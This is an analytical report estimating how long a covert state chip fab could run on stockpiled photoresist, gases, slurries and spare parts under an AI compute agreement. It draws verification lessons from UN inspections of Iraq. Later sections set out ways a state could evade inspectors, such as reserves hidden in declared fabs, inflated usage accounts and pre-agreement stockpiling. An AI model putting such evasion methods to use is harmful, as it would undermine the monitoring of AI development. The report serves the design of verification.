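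Patel and colleagues found other unlisted plants beside restricted ones. Pengjin was building one across the street from PXW, a restricted chipmaker in Huawei's network, and another stood next to an SMIC site. They argue, based largely on location and ownership, that the neighbours share equipment. Equipment could also arrive at a warehouse and move to a restricted fab later.

SMIC's output of 7 nm chips appears to have grown despite the controls. One of CSIS's sources put its combined capacity for 14 nm and 7 nm chips in 2023 at 35,000 wafers a month, with about a third used for 7 nm. That is nearly 12,000 wafers a month, more than twice the reference fab's output, though about half of the chips worked.

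Nikkei Asia reported that by early 2026 China as a whole was making fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips, presumably per month. If the count excludes 14 nm chips, as Nikkei's definition of "advanced" suggests, output had grown by less than 70% since 2023. One of Nikkei's sources said that the main bottleneck was still the quality and quantity of production. SMIC had nevertheless improved its 7 nm process, and Huawei uses the new version, N+3, for its latest phone and AI chips.

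TrendForce reported that SMIC as a whole ran at an average of 93.5% of capacity in 2025, and Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) reported that its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 36% higher than a year earlier. However, these figures include many older chips, so they are weak evidence of how well its 7 nm lines are supplied.

### Mikron

Mikron, in Zelenograd near Moscow, is Russia's largest chipmaker. It mainly makes 180 nm to 90 nm chips on 200 mm wafers, for uses such as bank cards and transport tickets. It can also make 65 nm chips in small quantities. The United States and its allies restricted technology exports to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Washington sanctioned Mikron itself at the end of March.

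There are no reliable public figures for Mikron's stocks or monthly output since then. Russia ran short of bank-card chips in the spring of 2022, but mainly because foreign chips stopped arriving while demand for domestic payment cards rose, so the shortage does not show whether Mikron lacked photoresist or spare parts.

Mikron's processes tolerate more variation in materials than those of a 7 nm fab, and many companies make suitable materials. Mikron can also use older machines, which have a large second-hand market. China did not join the sanctions and could supply many of the chemicals and wafers that a 90 nm fab needs. Russian firms have obtained restricted electronics and equipment through traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, and Mikron may well use similar routes.

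The Russian government has also paid for work on domestic photoresists and lithography machines. A machine completed in Zelenograd can make 350 nm chips, a generation from the 1990s, so it could not replace most of Mikron's scanners.

Mikron's survival is therefore weak evidence about the reference fab. It suggests that an older fab can keep operating under broad sanctions if at least one large industrial country still trades with it.

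### Why the new fab stopped and the others did not

| Fab | State when suppliers left | Reported stock | Supplies that continued | Output afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinhua | Pilot line | Unknown | Chinese equipment and some chemicals | Expected to stop after about four months |
| YMTC | Volume production | Unknown, but bought parts in advance | Dutch, Japanese and Chinese equipment | Fall forecast for 2023, then growth |
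| SMIC | Volume production of older chips; 7 nm in development | More than a year's consumable parts in 2020 | Equipment and parts from several countries | 7 nm production began and grew |
| Mikron | Volume production of older chips | Unknown | Chinese goods and probably indirect imports | Still producing |

A fab in volume production has installed its machines and adjusted them to work together. Its engineers have seen many of the faults that occur, and its purchasing records show what it uses. Jinhua was still learning its process from UMC, and stockpiled materials would not have replaced the vendors' help that its staff relied on to use the machines.

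But the ban also hit Jinhua before Chinese chipmakers had built up large stocks and before Chinese toolmakers could offer as many alternatives. Jinhua lost ASML's support altogether, while YMTC could still obtain Dutch equipment. A running fab might also have stopped if it had lost so much with so little preparation.

YMTC, SMIC and Mikron survived, and all three received deliveries throughout. YMTC and SMIC operated under the stricter US rules for about 46 months, from October 2022 to August 2026. If a fab started that period with *m* months' worth of a part in stock and used the part at a constant rate, the stock could have supplied at most *m*/46 of what the fab used.

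| Stock in October 2022 | Largest share of use that it could cover | Share that had to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 26% | 74% |
| 24 months | 52% | 48% |
| 36 months | 78% | 22% |

The remainder came from new deliveries, Chinese substitutes, repairs or longer use of each part. Both companies expanded, so they probably depended on these sources more than the table suggests. A sealed fab with the same stock would have had only repairs, longer use and whatever it could make itself. The 46 months are therefore best read as an upper limit on how long their stocks alone could have sustained them, unless the companies secretly held enough of everything to last longer.

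A hidden fab could buy a larger stock than either company did, though this would not help much with materials that degrade in storage, such as photoresist.

Huawei's chip stockpile is a clearer example of a company drawing down a finite reserve, although Huawei bought finished chips and did not run a fab. CSIS reports that Huawei amassed a two-year supply before the United States closed its remaining routes for buying chips in August 2020. To make the supply last, Huawei sold its Honor phone business and saved chips for network equipment and premium phones. Its revenue fell by 28.5% from 2020 to 2021. A hidden fab could also ration its supplies by making only its most valuable chips, but many of its materials would age faster than Huawei's chips did.

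### Chinese stocks and servicing in 2026

SMIC held $3.6 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, 23% more than a year earlier, according to Alpha Spread's *Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp*. That equals about three and a half months of revenue at the second-quarter 2026 rate. But a chipmaker's inventory includes unfinished wafers and finished chips as well as materials, so the total cannot be converted into months of supply. Part of the increase may reflect SMIC's growth. SMIC's *Interim Report* (2026) lists shortages of equipment, parts, raw materials and service support among general business risks, but does not say that any had occurred.

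Servicing could become harder to obtain if the US Congress passes the MATCH Act, which would restrict vendors' services. In 2024, Patel and colleagues considered a similar rule that would require a US licence to sell or service any machine with American content for a restricted fab. They predicted that it could leave existing fabs severely handicapped, or even inoperable, within six months.

Their prediction remains untested. YMTC lost its American engineers and recovered, but it could still get Dutch and Japanese equipment, which the stricter rule would also cover. Patel and colleagues were arguing for tighter controls, and Chinese companies have since had two more years to collect parts and learn repairs. Six months is plausible for a fab that lost all outside service without warning and had few spares, but it is probably too short for one that had trained its own engineers and stockpiled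 parts.

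## An estimate for a hidden fab of 5,000 wafers a month

The table below uses the endurance formula to estimate how long each main class of input would last, and so which would stop the reference fab first. The estimates assume that the state holds a 24-month supply of every input, that the newest stock is one or two months old at the cut-off, and that the fab uses nothing past its label date. Entries with an asterisk and the whole column on home production are judgements.

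| Material | Shelf life | Storage | Space for 24 months | Could a large state make it? | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresists | 6–12 months | Sealed, 5–10 °C | 19 m³ | In part | 4–11 months |
| Diborane mixture | 6 months | Gas room, ideally near 2 °C | 2 cylinders | Probably | 4–5 months |
| Disilane, germane | 12 months | Gas room | A few cylinders* | Probably | 10–11 months |
| Etching and cleaning gases | Mostly 24–36 months | Dry cylinders | 960 cylinders | Yes | 22–24 months |
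| Helium | 60 months compressed | Steel cylinders | 4,300 cylinders | Only with suitable gas fields | 24 months |
| Neon | No practical limit | Steel cylinders | 100 bottles | Yes, at steel mills | 24 months |
| Blank wafers | 18 months (recommended) | Dry nitrogen, about 5 °C | 400 m³ | In part | 16–17 months |
| Slurries | 6–12 months | Sealed, about 25 °C, no frost | 540–1,215 m³ | In part | 4–11 months |
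| Delicate metal precursors | 12 months* | Dry, oxygen-free steel containers | A cupboard | In a good laboratory | 10–11 months |
| Acids and solvents | Mostly years* | Tanks | Up to 16,500 m³ for sulphuric acid alone | Yes | 24 months, or no limit with a local plant |
| Spare parts and servicing | 5 years or more for most parts | Clean and dry | Depends on donor machines | Simple parts only | 12–36 months* |

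Shelf life limits how long the stockpiled photoresist, slurry, diborane and precursors last. Storage space limits how much acid the fab can hold and, to a lesser extent, how much helium. Spare parts are hard to stockpile because nobody knows in advance which ones will break.

The stock, excluding acids and spare parts, would fit in an unremarkable building. The wafers would take up 250 square metres, the gas cylinders 280 and the slurry 320–730, for a total of 850–1,260 square metres before aisles. The upper end is about a sixth of a football pitch.

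A fab can use nearly all of the perishable materials past their label dates, which are cautious limits. It can cool diborane, filter slurry, clean wafers and adjust the exposure dose for old resist. The materials differ more in how soon the fab can detect a mistake. An analyser can measure the strength of a diborane mixture before the gas reaches a wafer, but a subtle fault in a resist may appear only when finished chips fail, three months and 15,000 wafers later.

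### Three scenarios

The three scenarios below differ in how far the state is willing and able to go beyond the supplier's instructions. In the "label dates" scenario, the fab discards each material on its expiry date. In "extended use", it keeps its resists cold, uses old stock that passes testing, and recycles its gases. In "home supply", it blends its own resists and slurries from stored ingredients and gets bulk chemicals from local plants. All three start with a fab that is already running.

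| Assumption | Label dates | Extended use | Home supply | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts per month | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | Definition of the reference fab |
| Size of stock | 24 months | 24 months | 36 months | Judgement |
| Age of newest stock at cut-off | 1–2 months | 1–2 months | 1–2 months | Judgement |
| Life of photoresist | 6–12 months | 12–24 months | No limit; blended when needed | 6–12 from suppliers of simpler resists and the press; the rest judgement |
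| Life of slurry | 6–12 months | 12–24 months | No limit; milled when needed | 6–12 from one weak source; the rest judgement |
| Life of diborane | 6 months | 48 months at 2 °C | 48 months at 2 °C | Supplier's shelf life and another supplier's model |
| Life of disilane and germane | 12 months | 24 months | Made locally | 12 from a supplier; 24 from a review of storage studies; local production judgement |
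| Life of delicate precursors | 12 months | 24 months, with distillation | Made locally | Judgement |
| Life of wafers | 18 months | Limited only by stock, with cleaning | Limited only by stock, with cleaning | 18 from a supplier; the rest judgement |
| Helium recovered | None | 36% | 36% | Judgement |
| Neon recovered | None | 90% | 90% | Field and laboratory tests |
| Acids and solvents | Stored | Stored | Local plants | Scenario definition |
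| How long the machines last | 12–36 months | 12–36 months | 12–36 months | Judgement |

The results are:

| Scenario | Endurance | Limiting material | Wafers finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label dates | 4–5 months | Diborane, with short-lived resists and slurries close behind | 20,000–25,000 |
| Extended use | 10–23 months | Photoresist or slurry | 50,000–115,000 |
| Home supply | 12–36 months | Spare parts and servicing | 60,000–180,000 |

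The result based on label dates is a minimum, because no operator facing a shutdown would throw away a working cylinder over its label. A small, cheap refrigerator for the two diborane cylinders would raise the limit to 4–11 months, and the resists and slurries would then set it. If every resist and slurry carried a 12-month label, the fab could run for 10 or 11 months without using anything past its date except diborane.

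In the extended-use scenario, the range is 10 to 23 months. The lower end assumes a product with a six-month shelf life that was two months old at the cut-off and lasts twice as long as its label states (2 × 6 − 2 = 10). The upper end assumes that every resist and slurry has a 12-month shelf life, was one month old at the cut-off, and also lasts twice as long as labelled (2 × 12 − 1 = 23). If the fab depends on 20 such products and each independently has a 95% chance of lasting that long, the chance that all of them do is only 36%. The lower half of the range therefore seems more likely than the upper half, unless the engineers can substitute one product for another.

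If the fab refrigerated its resists but discarded slurry on the label date, it would still run out of usable slurry and have to stop after 4–11 months. This makes its endurance hard to estimate from outside, because there is even less public evidence on how slurries age than on how resists do.

Recycling helium and neon does not extend these estimates, because other materials run out first. It does reduce the stockpile needed. At 36% recovery, a 24-month supply of helium takes about 2,800 cylinders instead of 4,300. Recycling would affect how long the fab could run only if the state held as little helium as commercial chipmakers do.

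The home-supply scenario removes the chemical limits but not those set by the machines. Its lower end, 12 months, is barely longer than that of the extended-use scenario, because a fab with fresh resist still stops if it cannot repair its scanners. Its upper end assumes trained engineers, plenty of spare laser modules and at least one donor machine. It also assumes that the state has the recipes for its resists and can reproduce them consistently. A state that can do all this could probably make resist indefinitely. How long its fab lasted would then depend far more on its ability to make or salvage machine parts than on the size of its chemical stockpile.

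### What changes the answer

The table shows how the estimate changes under different assumptions about the rate of production, the age of the stock and the success of requalification. Each cell gives the number of months the fab could keep running, followed by the number of wafers it would finish. For the slower fab, half of the wear on machines is assumed to depend on use and half on time.

| Change | Label dates | Extended use | Home supply |
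|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4–5; 20,000–25,000 | 10–23; 50,000–115,000 | 12–36; 60,000–180,000 |
| 2,500 wafer starts a month | 4–5; 10,000–12,500 | 10–23; 25,000–57,500 | 16–48; 40,000–120,000 |
| Newest stock 4 months old | 2; 10,000 | 8–20; 40,000–100,000 | No change |
| One resist fails requalification | Does not apply | 4–11; 20,000–55,000 | 10–23; 50,000–115,000 |

In the first two scenarios, halving the wafer starts halves the total output, because ageing determines how long the fab can run. Under home supply, slower running extends the life of the machines, but total output still falls by a third. A hidden fab would therefore make the most chips by running at full speed from the first day. Its operators might still run it slowly to use less electricity or receive fewer lorries.

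A better way to stretch a stock limited by quantity is to stop starting new wafers about three months before the end and use the remaining materials to finish those already in progress. This yields about 7,500 more finished wafers than stopping abruptly, which would leave 15,000 unfinished wafers on the line with, on average, half of their materials used. It does not help when the limit is an expiry date, because the materials it saves go bad anyway.

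Each month that resist has aged before the cut-off shortens the time the fab can run by one month. This loss is large if the fab discards resist at its labelled expiry date and modest if it keeps using it. The fab would therefore run for less time after a sudden cut-off than after a planned one, because resist bought on ordinary terms may have only three months of guaranteed life left, which is no longer than it takes to finish a wafer.

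The table shows the worst kind of failed requalification, in which one resist becomes unusable on its label date and no other can print its layers. Under extended use, the fab would then be back to 4–11 months. Under home supply, if a home-made resist failed, the fab would have 10–23 months if it had kept some cold-stored bottles. A milder failure might stop production for three months while the engineers corrected the process and ran new test wafers. The fab could not make up the lost output later, because the stock would keep ageing during those months.

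### From months to chips

A large AI chip has a die, the rectangle of silicon cut from the wafer, of about 830 mm². That is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and about 62 of them fit on a 300 mm wafer. If 40% work, the reference fab makes

**62 dies × 40% × 5,000 wafers = 124,000 good dies a month.**

This is somewhat below the 150,000 given at the start of the report, which assumed slightly smaller dies and a 50% yield. The 40% yield is a judgement. One of CSIS's sources put the yield of SMIC's 7 nm line at about half in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* reports that only about one in five dies meets the requirements of Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer that uses SMIC. At that yield, the fab would make 62,000 a month.

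Smaller dies would let the fab make many more chips from each wafer. The share of good dies falls exponentially as their area grows, according to the research group Epoch AI. It suggests that this is why Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, reduced the dies in its newest model, the Ascend 950, from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm². Each Ascend 950 contains two dies. If random defects cause all the failures behind the 40% yield, about 64% of 400 mm² dies would work. A wafer would hold about 143 dies, of which 92 would be good, enough for 46 two-die chips instead of 25 single-die ones. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some dies fail for other reasons and some chips would fail when two dies are joined in a package.

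Analysts often compare chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 950 has roughly half of an H100's computing performance. Its two dies have about the same combined area as one large die from the reference fab, and SMIC makes them with its latest 7 nm process, so it is reasonable to count each of the hidden fab's large dies as 0.5 H100e. This gives 62,000 H100e a month.

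| Scenario | Good dies | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Label dates | 0.5–0.6 million | 0.25–0.3 million |
| Extended use | 1.2–2.9 million | 0.6–1.4 million |
| Home supply | 1.5–4.5 million | 0.7–2.2 million |

The home-supply totals are too high, because a fab whose machines are slowly failing would not keep making 5,000 wafers a month. If its output fell at a constant rate to zero, the totals would be half as large.

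A fab that started empty at the cut-off would complete only 5,000–10,000 wafers in the label-dates scenario, because of the three-month cycle time. Three months may be optimistic for a Chinese fab. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes around eight months from wafer start to a packaged Ascend chip. If six of those months passed inside the fab, a fab that started empty would finish no wafers in the label-dates scenario.

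### Compared with China's known output

Over a full year, the reference fab would make about 1.5 million dies, equivalent to 740,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million, equivalent to 880,000 H100e, in 2026. A fab with 5,000 wafer starts a month could therefore produce about 84% as much computing power as Huawei's 2026 output, but only about 3% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship.

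That seems too much for a fab about a quarter the size of all China's advanced production, which Nikkei puts at under 20,000 wafers a month. But some of those wafers go to Huawei's phone chips and other companies' products, and Epoch AI thinks the real constraint on Huawei in 2026 is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the main die. A hidden fab would need memory and advanced packaging too. Chinese-made HBM will be enough for only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year, which is fewer than the number of dies the reference fab would make in two months.

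The hidden fab would also be smaller relative to China's industry if expansion goes as planned. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites Nikkei's sources on a target of 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years. The hidden fab's output would be 5% of that.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because a suitable plant would be too large and complex to build in secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also judges that covertly building a chip supply chain would be very difficult. Both judgements concern getting a hidden fab to work, which the scenarios assume has already happened. The reference fab is also less ambitious than the one Koopmanschap and Barten consider, since its chips would be well behind the frontier.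 They expect covert fabs to become more feasible if less powerful chips become enough to break an agreement.

### Compared with a covert AI project

The most detailed published assumptions for estimating how much these chips would add to a secret AI programme come from *AI 2040: Plan A*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released this scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation for how governments should handle AI. In it, the United States and China agree to locate all existing AI chips, control the supply of new ones and keep all of them in data centres that each side can audit.

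A supplement to the scenario estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and that both sides acted competently. A reader quotes the estimate in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by the same group. The median estimate at the time was 1.5 million H100e, which a reply there describes as the figure before accounting for detection.

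The reference fab would need about 24 months to make 1.5 million H100e. It would add at most a fifth to the diverted chips under label dates and between 40% and 95% under extended use, and it could more than double them under home supply. This comparison slightly overstates the fab's contribution, because the diverted chips would be available from the start, while the fab would produce its chips month by month.

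In the scenario, extra computing power helps determine how long the deal stays safe. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the project, says a covert programme with 1.5% of existing chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Doubling the hidden chips would presumably shorten that time, though not necessarily by half, since the programme would also need better algorithms. The account treats controlling new production as the easy part of the deal, because only a few factories can make AI chips and inspectors could visit them all. A hidden fab that ran for a year or more would undermine that assumption.

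Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e reached China through smuggling by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The reference fab would take almost 11 months to match the median. A state that could still smuggle chips might well prefer to, because it would get better chips, with their memory already attached, and would not have to hide a factory. The fab becomes more attractive if an agreement closes the smuggling routes.

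### Making the chips early and hiding them

In the scenario so far, the state stores materials and makes the chips later. It could instead run the fab at full speed while deliveries continue, then hide the chips. The resist would be fresh, the vendors might still be servicing the machines, and a later supply cut-off could not affect the chips already made.

Finished chips store well. Chipmakers routinely keep stocks of finished but unpackaged dies, called die banks. The dies should last for many years in dry nitrogen. Packaged chips absorb some moisture, but baking removes it. A year's output from the reference fab, 1.5 million good dies, would weigh just over two tonnes and contain about one cubic metre of silicon. In protective trays, it would fit into a single shipping container. The materials for making the same dies would fill a large part of a warehouse, even without the acids.

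Half-finished wafers are harder to keep, because some steps have to follow each other within hours, before the surface oxidises or picks up contamination. The fab would have to store them at a stable point, such as just after adding a protective film. The natural point is after the transistors and the finest wiring, when most of the work that needs ArF resist is done. If the stored wafers needed only half the usual steps, the fab could finish about twice as many a month. In the label-dates scenario, it would finish 40,000–50,000 wafers before the diborane expired, instead of 20,000–25,000. That assumes the remaining steps are spread evenly over the machines, which is optimistic, since the scanners for the finest layers would stand idle while others were overloaded.

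Chinese companies have already stored chip components on a large scale. *The H20 Problem*, an article from the American think tank IFP, notes that Huawei stockpiled both dies and HBM before export controls took effect, and that TSMC made more than three million advanced dies for Chinese firms' AI work. According to Epoch AI, Chinese firms had collected more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks by the time controls on them began in December 2024, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Huawei drew on its stores through 2025, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Huawei's plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026 includes dies already in inventory, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

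Stored chips lose value as better ones appear. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in performance per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times by next year, so a die stored in a container for two years would be much further behind competing chips than when it was made. The loss would be smaller under an agreement that slowed chip development everywhere. A state could also avoid storing the chips by using them immediately in a hidden data centre, but it would then have to conceal the power supply and cooling.

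A state that expects an agreement like the one in *AI 2040* has another reason to start production early. The plan relies on finding the largest data centres by their size and power use, and on tracing most other chips through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. Astral Codex Ten reports that the project expects to find 98.5% of existing chips in these ways. Dies that a hidden fab had made before the deal would not appear in those firms' records.

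## What stocks and shelf lives can tell inspectors

Inspectors have tried before to find a hidden factory through the materials it used. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological weapons, but Iraq insisted it had only done research. Inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) challenged that claim with purchase records for growth media, the powdered nutrients used to grow bacteria.

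### Iraq's growth media

UNSCOM (1995) compared what Iraq had bought with what it could have used. In 1988, a state import agency bought nearly 39 tonnes of growth media, supposedly for hospitals to diagnose infections. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the purchase would have lasted at least 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five. Hospitals could have used about one tonne in that time, and the other 38 tonnes had no plausible medical purpose.

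Growth media spoil quickly once a container is open, so hospitals normally get packs of 0.1 to 1 kg, but Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kg, which suit large-scale production. The media were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacteria that make botulinum toxin, but the order left out the types that hospitals used most.

UNSCOM found about 22 tonnes still in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to hospitals, where rioters destroyed the powder and the paperwork after the war. But hospitals in regions without riots had apparently received none, and Iraq never resupplied the hospitals that had lost theirs, although it had plenty left. Iraq also produced delivery documents that it later admitted it had "recreated".

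Inspections of the main factory, Al Hakam, had not established what it was for. *Examples of lessons learned* (2005), by UNSCOM's successor UNMOVIC, describes visits every year from 1991 to 1994. Iraq presented the site as a civilian plant for products such as animal feed. The inspectors noticed air defences, bunker-like buildings and a weak business case, but Iraq had cleaned the site before they arrived, and their samples tested negative. They also assumed that nobody would grow deadly bacteria in a plant with such poor safety equipment.

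The purchase data were harder to conceal because other people also held them. According to the United Nations (2003), former suppliers told UNSCOM about the media and equipment they had sold. *New Era Threat*, a Middle East Policy Council article, dates UNSCOM's discovery of the imports to late 1994. On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted making biological agents at Al Hakam.

The growth media were probably only one reason for the admission. UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) recounts that Iraq had offered to discuss its biological work if the prospects for lifting sanctions improved, while still denying that it had put the agents into weapons. In mid-August, after General Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

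### Expired media and missing anthrax

Once Iraq had admitted using media to make weapons, the unexplained amount fell from 17 tonnes to about 2. By then, all the media bought in 1988 were past their guarantee. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999) relays the manufacturers' advice that the media would still be usable if Iraq had stored them properly, particularly away from moisture. Inspectors were still tracking expired powder four years later. UN News' *UN inspectors in Iraq probe missile development facilities* (2003) describes a team watching the destruction of a small amount at two sites in Baghdad.

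By March 2003, UNMOVIC had counted about 43 tonnes of imports and could account for the total to within a few percent. That was not accurate enough, because UNMOVIC calculated that 140 kg of yeast extract, about 0.3% of the imports by weight, would be enough to make 7,000 litres of anthrax. Iraq said that 167 kg had been lost or stolen. The inspectors saw little point in asking further about yeast extract, because the answers were unlikely to make the figures more precise.

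UNMOVIC also estimated how much Iraq could have made with its fermenters, the tanks in which the bacteria grow. The fermenters had enough spare capacity for another 7,000 litres of botulinum toxin, but too little of the right growth media was missing to make that much. For anthrax, the spare capacity and the missing media were both sufficient for another 7,000 litres. Inspectors could estimate a hidden fab's maximum output in the same way, by calculating how much its machines and its materials could each support and taking the lower figure.

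Such calculations show how much a state could have made, which is easy to confuse with how much it did make. In September 2002, the US State Department wrote that UN experts had concluded that Iraq "actually produced" two to four times as much of most agents as it had declared, but the experts had estimated only how much it could have produced. UNMOVIC did strongly presume that Iraq had failed to destroy about 10,000 litres of anthrax, which might still exist, but it based this partly on other information.

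The missing growth media were good evidence of a past biological weapons programme but poor evidence of a current one. The US-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found no direct evidence of military biological work after 1996. It judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its remaining stocks of agent in 1991 and 1992. But it learned that Iraq had tried to develop its own growth media to get round sanctions. Several sources said Iraq had researched and produced a bacterial pesticide at Al Hakam until 1996 as a cover for keeping the plant's equipment and capability.

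### Which missing stocks still matter

UN inspectors considered how Iraq's missing stocks had aged when deciding which were still dangerous. According to UNMOVIC, the purity of Iraq's sarin, a nerve agent, fell below the acceptable minimum within 3 to 12 months. Botulinum toxin from before the 1991 war would have lost most or all of its strength by 2003, while anthrax spores could survive if Iraq had stored them well.

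A state's claim that a missing stock has decayed deserves less trust. Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and that the agent would have degraded long ago. When UNSCOM tested a dozen similar shells from a former storage site, the mustard was still 94–97% pure after seven years.

For chips, this reasoning makes a missing batch of photoresist much less worrying after five years than a missing set of laser modules. But inspectors would need to know how long resist lasts in good storage. They could find out by keeping sealed bottles from the same production batches at several temperatures and testing them every few months. After a few years, they could use measured lifetimes instead of the dates on the labels.

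Inspectors should also watch fabs dispose of expired materials. Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons and materials in 1991, which left inspectors unable to confirm how much had existed. If a chipmaker poured away old resist without witnesses, inspectors would be equally unable to confirm how much it had held, even if it had nothing to hide.

### How often a hidden fab has to buy

A hidden fab needs a new delivery of any material that spoils at least once every L − a months, where L is the material's usable life and a is its age on arrival. The state may need to buy a long-lasting material only once, which it can do before the agreement begins.

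The table shows what this means for a fab that receives its last legal delivery just before the agreement and is meant to run for ten years. Each delivery is two months old on arrival. The last column assumes that inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing each later purchase, independently of the others. The 10% is an invented figure, used to show how the chance of detection grows with the number of purchases.

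| Material | Usable life | Longest gap between deliveries | Later purchases in ten years | Chance of noticing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diborane, by its label | 6 months | 4 months | 29 | 95% |
| Photoresist, by a 12-month label | 12 months | 10 months | 11 | 69% |
| Photoresist, kept cold and retested | 24 months | 22 months | 5 | 41% |
| Diborane, kept at 2 °C | 48 months | 46 months | 2 | 19% |
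| Neon | No practical limit | None | 0 | 0% |

The real odds would probably rise more slowly, because a smuggling route that works once is likely to work again. The state could also learn to make some materials itself, and each one would leave inspectors with one less set of purchases to detect, as home-made growth media would have done in Iraq. Inspectors should therefore focus on materials that spoil quickly and still come from abroad. The most promising is ArF photoresist, as long as the state cannot make the right grades.

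Monitoring small deliveries is feasible, at least when the buyer is already under suspicion. Under a UN system for Iraq's imports, Iraq and the exporting governments were both supposed to report sales of sensitive goods, so inspectors could compare the two accounts. Hansard (1998), the record of the British Parliament, lists an export licence for only 10 kg of growth media, which went to the World Health Organization in 1997. That is about the weight of three bottles of photoresist. Requiring the whole chip industry to report sales this small would produce a huge number of reports, nearly all about ordinary sales.

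### Why old records matter

A state that planned ahead would make its important purchases before anyone was watching, so inspectors would have to look for them in older records. How far back they need to go depends on the material. For photoresist that lasts 24 months at most, they would need about two years of records from before the agreement. For spare parts that keep for five years and may take 40 months to arrive, they would need more than eight years of orders. For neon or a complete machine, there is no natural limit on how far back the purchase could have been made.

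Suppliers' records are more useful than the buyer's, because a state can rewrite its own files but not the accounts of a company abroad. But companies close, merge or delete old data, so governments should require suppliers to preserve their sales records while negotiations are still going on.

Inspectors can also use old records to decide where to look next. UNSCOM wanted to focus its work inside Iraq on technologies the country had mastered, and its import checks on goods Iraq would have to buy abroad. In a chipmaking state, the same approach would mean visiting domestic resist plants and tracking imports of laser modules and scanner optics.

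A large purchase made before an agreement would be weaker evidence than Iraq's 39 tonnes. Chinese chipmakers have bought years' worth of some supplies because they feared sanctions, and a state could give the same explanation for purchases meant for a secret reserve. Inspectors would need to count the stocks in declared warehouses on the day the agreement begins, then compare the count with earlier sales.

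### Reserves inside declared fabs

The materials for an undeclared fab may already be stored at a declared one. A two-month stock at a declared fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month would supply the reference fab for 20 months. That stock would include 16,000 litres of photoresist.

Such a reserve also never gets older than a few months, because the declared fab uses its oldest bottles first and replaces them with new ones. A state could maintain the reserve this way for years, then move all of it to the hidden fab when it decided to break the agreement. Limiting declared stocks would help, but even a one-month stock at the larger fab would last the reference fab ten months. A tighter limit would put honest chipmakers at risk of running out of materials after an earthquake or shipping delay.

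Inspectors could look for smaller, regular transfers by checking each fab's accounts:

**unexplained amount = opening stock + deliveries − recorded use − closing stock**

The result depends on the recorded use, which a fab can easily overstate. Suppose China reaches its target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month. If its fabs reported using 2.1 mL of photoresist per coat but used only 2 mL, the difference over 80 coats per wafer would be 800 litres a month, exactly what the reference fab needs. An accounting error of 5% could therefore hide the reference fab's entire supply. Even in Iraq, a much simpler case, the balance closed only to within a few percent.

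A state that knew how inspectors did the calculation could also choose figures that fit. In July 1995, UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its accounts of production and media use to explain the missing powder. To make this harder in a fab, inspectors could measure how much resist the coating machines dispense and compare the amounts with those at similar fabs. Blank wafers would also be a useful check, because they are easy to count and a fab cannot claim to have used a few percent more silicon in each one.

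### How long there may be no signal

If a hidden fab can run for E months without deliveries, inspectors who watch only new deliveries may see nothing for that long. They should plan for the longest plausible figure, which is 23 months in the extended-use scenario, where the fab keeps using old materials that pass its tests.

The timeline below assumes that the fab is already running when the agreement begins and that it makes 62,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) a month. It also assumes that, after the first new purchase, inspectors need three months to receive the sales data and another three to investigate.

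| Months after the last delivery | What inspectors learn from deliveries | Chips made so far |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Nothing | 0.7 million H100e |
| 23 | Nothing yet, but the fab has to buy again | 1.4 million H100e |
| 29 | They confirm the purchase | 1.8 million H100e, if the fab received it |

If suppliers refuse the order, the fab stops at month 23 with 1.4 million H100e. A state that wanted only one million could stop after about 16 months without buying more materials. In that case, monitoring deliveries would have limited how much the state could make but would not have revealed the fab. An agreement that aims to catch a violation within a year needs another way to find the fab in that time.

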